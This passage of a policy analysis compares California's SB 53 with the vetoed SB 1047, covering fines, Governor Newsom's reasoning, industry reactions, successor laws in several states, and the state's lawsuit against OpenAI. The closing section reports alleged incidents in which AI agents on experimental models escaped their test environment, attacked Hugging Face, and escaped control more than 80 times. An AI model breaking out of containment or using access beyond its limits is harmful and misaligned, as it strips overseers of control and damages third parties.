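The new fine is a weak deterrent, and bad publicity may deter developers more. A developer that skips $5 million of tests, with a 30 percent chance of paying the maximum for one violation, faces an expected fine of $300,000. At the same odds, the expected fine for a $200 million model under the July 2024 text of SB 1047 would have been $6 million. The developer could also avoid the new fine by rewriting its framework before skipping the tests, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

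SB 53 is close to the scheme Anthropic proposed in July 2024, but it lacks the liability that was supposed to make companies write good plans. A victim of a catastrophe can still sue under ordinary negligence law, and the company's published framework might serve as evidence, but SB 53 does not direct courts to consider the framework's quality.

SB 53 also meets four of the five Anthropic requests that the Legislature had refused in 2024. It gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, doesn't require cloud providers to check their customers, excludes lawful activity of the federal government and has no catch-all category of harm. It partly meets the fifth request, for narrower whistleblower protection, by limiting its new protections to staff who work on safety risks. Other employees keep their rights under the state's general whistleblower law. This overlap doesn't show that Anthropic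 obtained the changes, since other companies would have benefited from them too.

### Newsom's reasons for signing

*Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) calls the expert report "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively" and does not mention the bill's predecessor, SB 1047. Newsom expected the law to help the state monitor and respond to safety incidents, and thought California could offer other governments a blueprint while there was no comprehensive federal policy.

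Newsom also praised a clause that lets developers meet the incident-reporting rules by complying with a federal standard, if the Office of Emergency Services finds that standard at least substantially equivalent. He asked the Legislature to align the rest of the law with any future federal standards, as long as they were no weaker. This partly answers the 2024 complaint from OpenAI and others about conflicting state and federal rules.

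In the message, Newsom did not mention small models, which had been central to his veto. SB 53 is more open to his criticism on this point than SB 1047 was, because it covers only "foundation models", which it defines as trained on broad data, designed for generality and adaptable to many tasks. A specialised biology model falls outside the law however much computing was used to train it. SB 53 also does not take into account whether a company uses its model in a high-risk setting such as a hospital, an omission Newsom had criticised in SB 1047.

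Wiener thanked the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation" in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). A year earlier, he had complained that the governor's office did not engage with his office. The same release includes a joint statement by Cuéllar, Chayes and Li saying that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so her joining the statement is one of the clearer changes of position between the two bills, though the statement falls short of a full endorsement.

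### How the companies responded

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, before the final votes. It would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. This is consistent with its position in 2024, when it acknowledged the danger and offered to support SB 1047 if the bill was amended.

OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had joined certain federal or European safety arrangements. After he signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed its path towards alignment with the federal government. Meta called the law a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz approved of some provisions for start-ups but still objected to a state regulating how companies develop models, one of its main objections to SB 1047.

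Meta's change of tone is harder to interpret than Anthropic's endorsement, because a company has little to gain from attacking a law it must now obey. Meta had also objected in 2024 to duties on open-weight developers, most of which SB 53 left out. It could therefore welcome the new law without having changed its mind about SB 1047 or the dangers of frontier AI.

The Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm had sponsored SB 1047, called SB 53 a "weaker sequel" in its AI Safety Newsletter.

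The law has not so far produced the exodus that opponents predicted from SB 1047. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and California's AI industry attracted $366 billion in venture capital that year, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This shows that a state law on frontier AI need not drive investors away, but it is weak evidence about how they would have responded to SB 1047, which would have cost developers more.

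### Inferring Newsom's reasons from two decisions

Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, so he could not have considered any feature it shares with SB 1047 enough to justify a veto that year. Unless his views had changed, those features were not enough in 2024 either. They include the compute threshold, rules for California alone, the aim of preventing catastrophes that have not yet happened, and state enforcement before any harm, although SB 53's fines are much smaller.

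The result for the compute threshold is the most informative, because Newsom had criticised the threshold in writing. He may have disliked it only when it triggered heavy duties. A crude size test matters less if a harmless large model then requires some paperwork rather than audits and a shutdown system. The threshold may also never have been his main concern.

The provisions that appear only in SB 1047 are harder to assess. Newsom might have vetoed the bill over its duty of care, its audits, its shutdown rule, its ban on risky releases or the cost of all of them together. Wiener wrote SB 53 after the veto and had reason to drop anything that might put the new bill at risk, so the absence of these provisions is better evidence of what he thought Newsom might reject than of what Newsom had objected to.

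Newsom could have signed the lighter bill without changing his view of the danger. A governor who saw a 10 percent chance of a $10 billion catastrophe would face an expected loss of $1 billion. He might veto a strong bill that cost the state $500 million if it removed less than half of that risk. He would sign a weaker bill that cost $20 million and removed only 2.5 percent of the risk, because he would value that reduction at $25 million.

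The expert report also gave Newsom a basis for acting and some protection from critics, and his staff had helped shape the bill. Models had become more capable, which the Legislature cited as a reason for SB 53. These changes would fit either explanation of the 2024 veto, that Newsom sincerely wanted better evidence or that he wanted a cheaper law and a respectable process.

Federal politics had changed too. President Trump had revoked the Biden order from which SB 1047 took its compute threshold, and California could no longer expect Washington to build on it. Congress had also rejected a proposed ban on state AI regulation in the summer of 2025, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. In 2024 Newsom could veto SB 1047 while federal agencies were developing safety guidance. By the time he signed SB 53, his office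 was citing the failure of federal policy as a reason for a state law.

Pressure from Washington continued after Newsom signed SB 53. In November 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta and other state attorneys general opposed a new attempt to override state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). The dispute affects how long the law will last, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

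### Where the dropped provisions went

California returned to outside assessment with SB 813, a law by Senator Jerry McNerney. His office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes it as the country's first framework for independent, third-party assessments of AI safety risks. As described, the framework is more modest than SB 1047's compulsory yearly audits.

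Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 proposed a state registry of AI auditors. Her committee had tried in June 2024 to make developers use state-accredited auditors, and a registry would address part of the same problem by making it clearer who was doing the audits. Illinois's SB 315 also provides for audits. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that some members of Congress have proposed independent security audits for developers of the most powerful models.

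New York revived two other features of SB 1047. Its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, the same deadline that Anthropic had wanted California to extend. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers, much as Wiener had first proposed with the Frontier Model Division.

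California has brought back small parts of the Division's work. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incident reports without naming the companies, a task dropped from SB 1047 in August 2024. Bonta also planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Those hires would give his office some of the expertise it would have lacked under the final SB 1047.

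A shutdown requirement has come back only as a proposal, in a September 2026 order in which Newsom asked state agencies how to require a "kill switch". SB 53 omits the general duty of care, which both sides argued over in 2024, and that duty has had no comparable revival in California.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's main legal action over the safety of a frontier developer's models relies on laws older than SB 53. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when agents running on its experimental models reached the internet during a test and attacked Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes.

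The complaint makes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. It makes no separate claim under SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, which lets the state rely on violations of other statutes. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own policies. SB 53 prohibits similar conduct when it concerns catastrophic risk or a developer's published framework.

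Bonta is using the older laws to seek a court order requiring OpenAI to test its models safely, a remedy SB 53 does not offer. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One maximum fine under SB 53 equals the penalty for 400 such violations, but courts have sometimes counted every misleading communication separately, so the total could be much larger.

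It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. The law requires a report when a loss of control causes death or bodily injury, or when a catastrophic risk has led to harm, and the attack doesn't clearly fit either description. A report is also required when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but lawyers could argue over whether breaking out of a test environment is deception.

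SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly, including autonomous behaviour no user had requested if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI would have found it harder to argue that the attack did not count, and would have had 72 hours to report it. But under both bills, the deadline starts when the developer learns of the incident. OpenAI says it learned of this one from Hugging Face, so a shorter deadline would not have helped it notice sooner.

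SB 1047 might have made more difference to the investigation. Bonta's office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Under SB 1047 the Attorney General could have demanded the company's unredacted safety protocol and its latest audit report. SB 53 makes developers keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but it does not expressly give the Attorney General access to them.

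Bonta writes in the complaint that OpenAI reported to his office more than 80 cases in which its agents escaped its control during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these were the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that it said every major laboratory has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.
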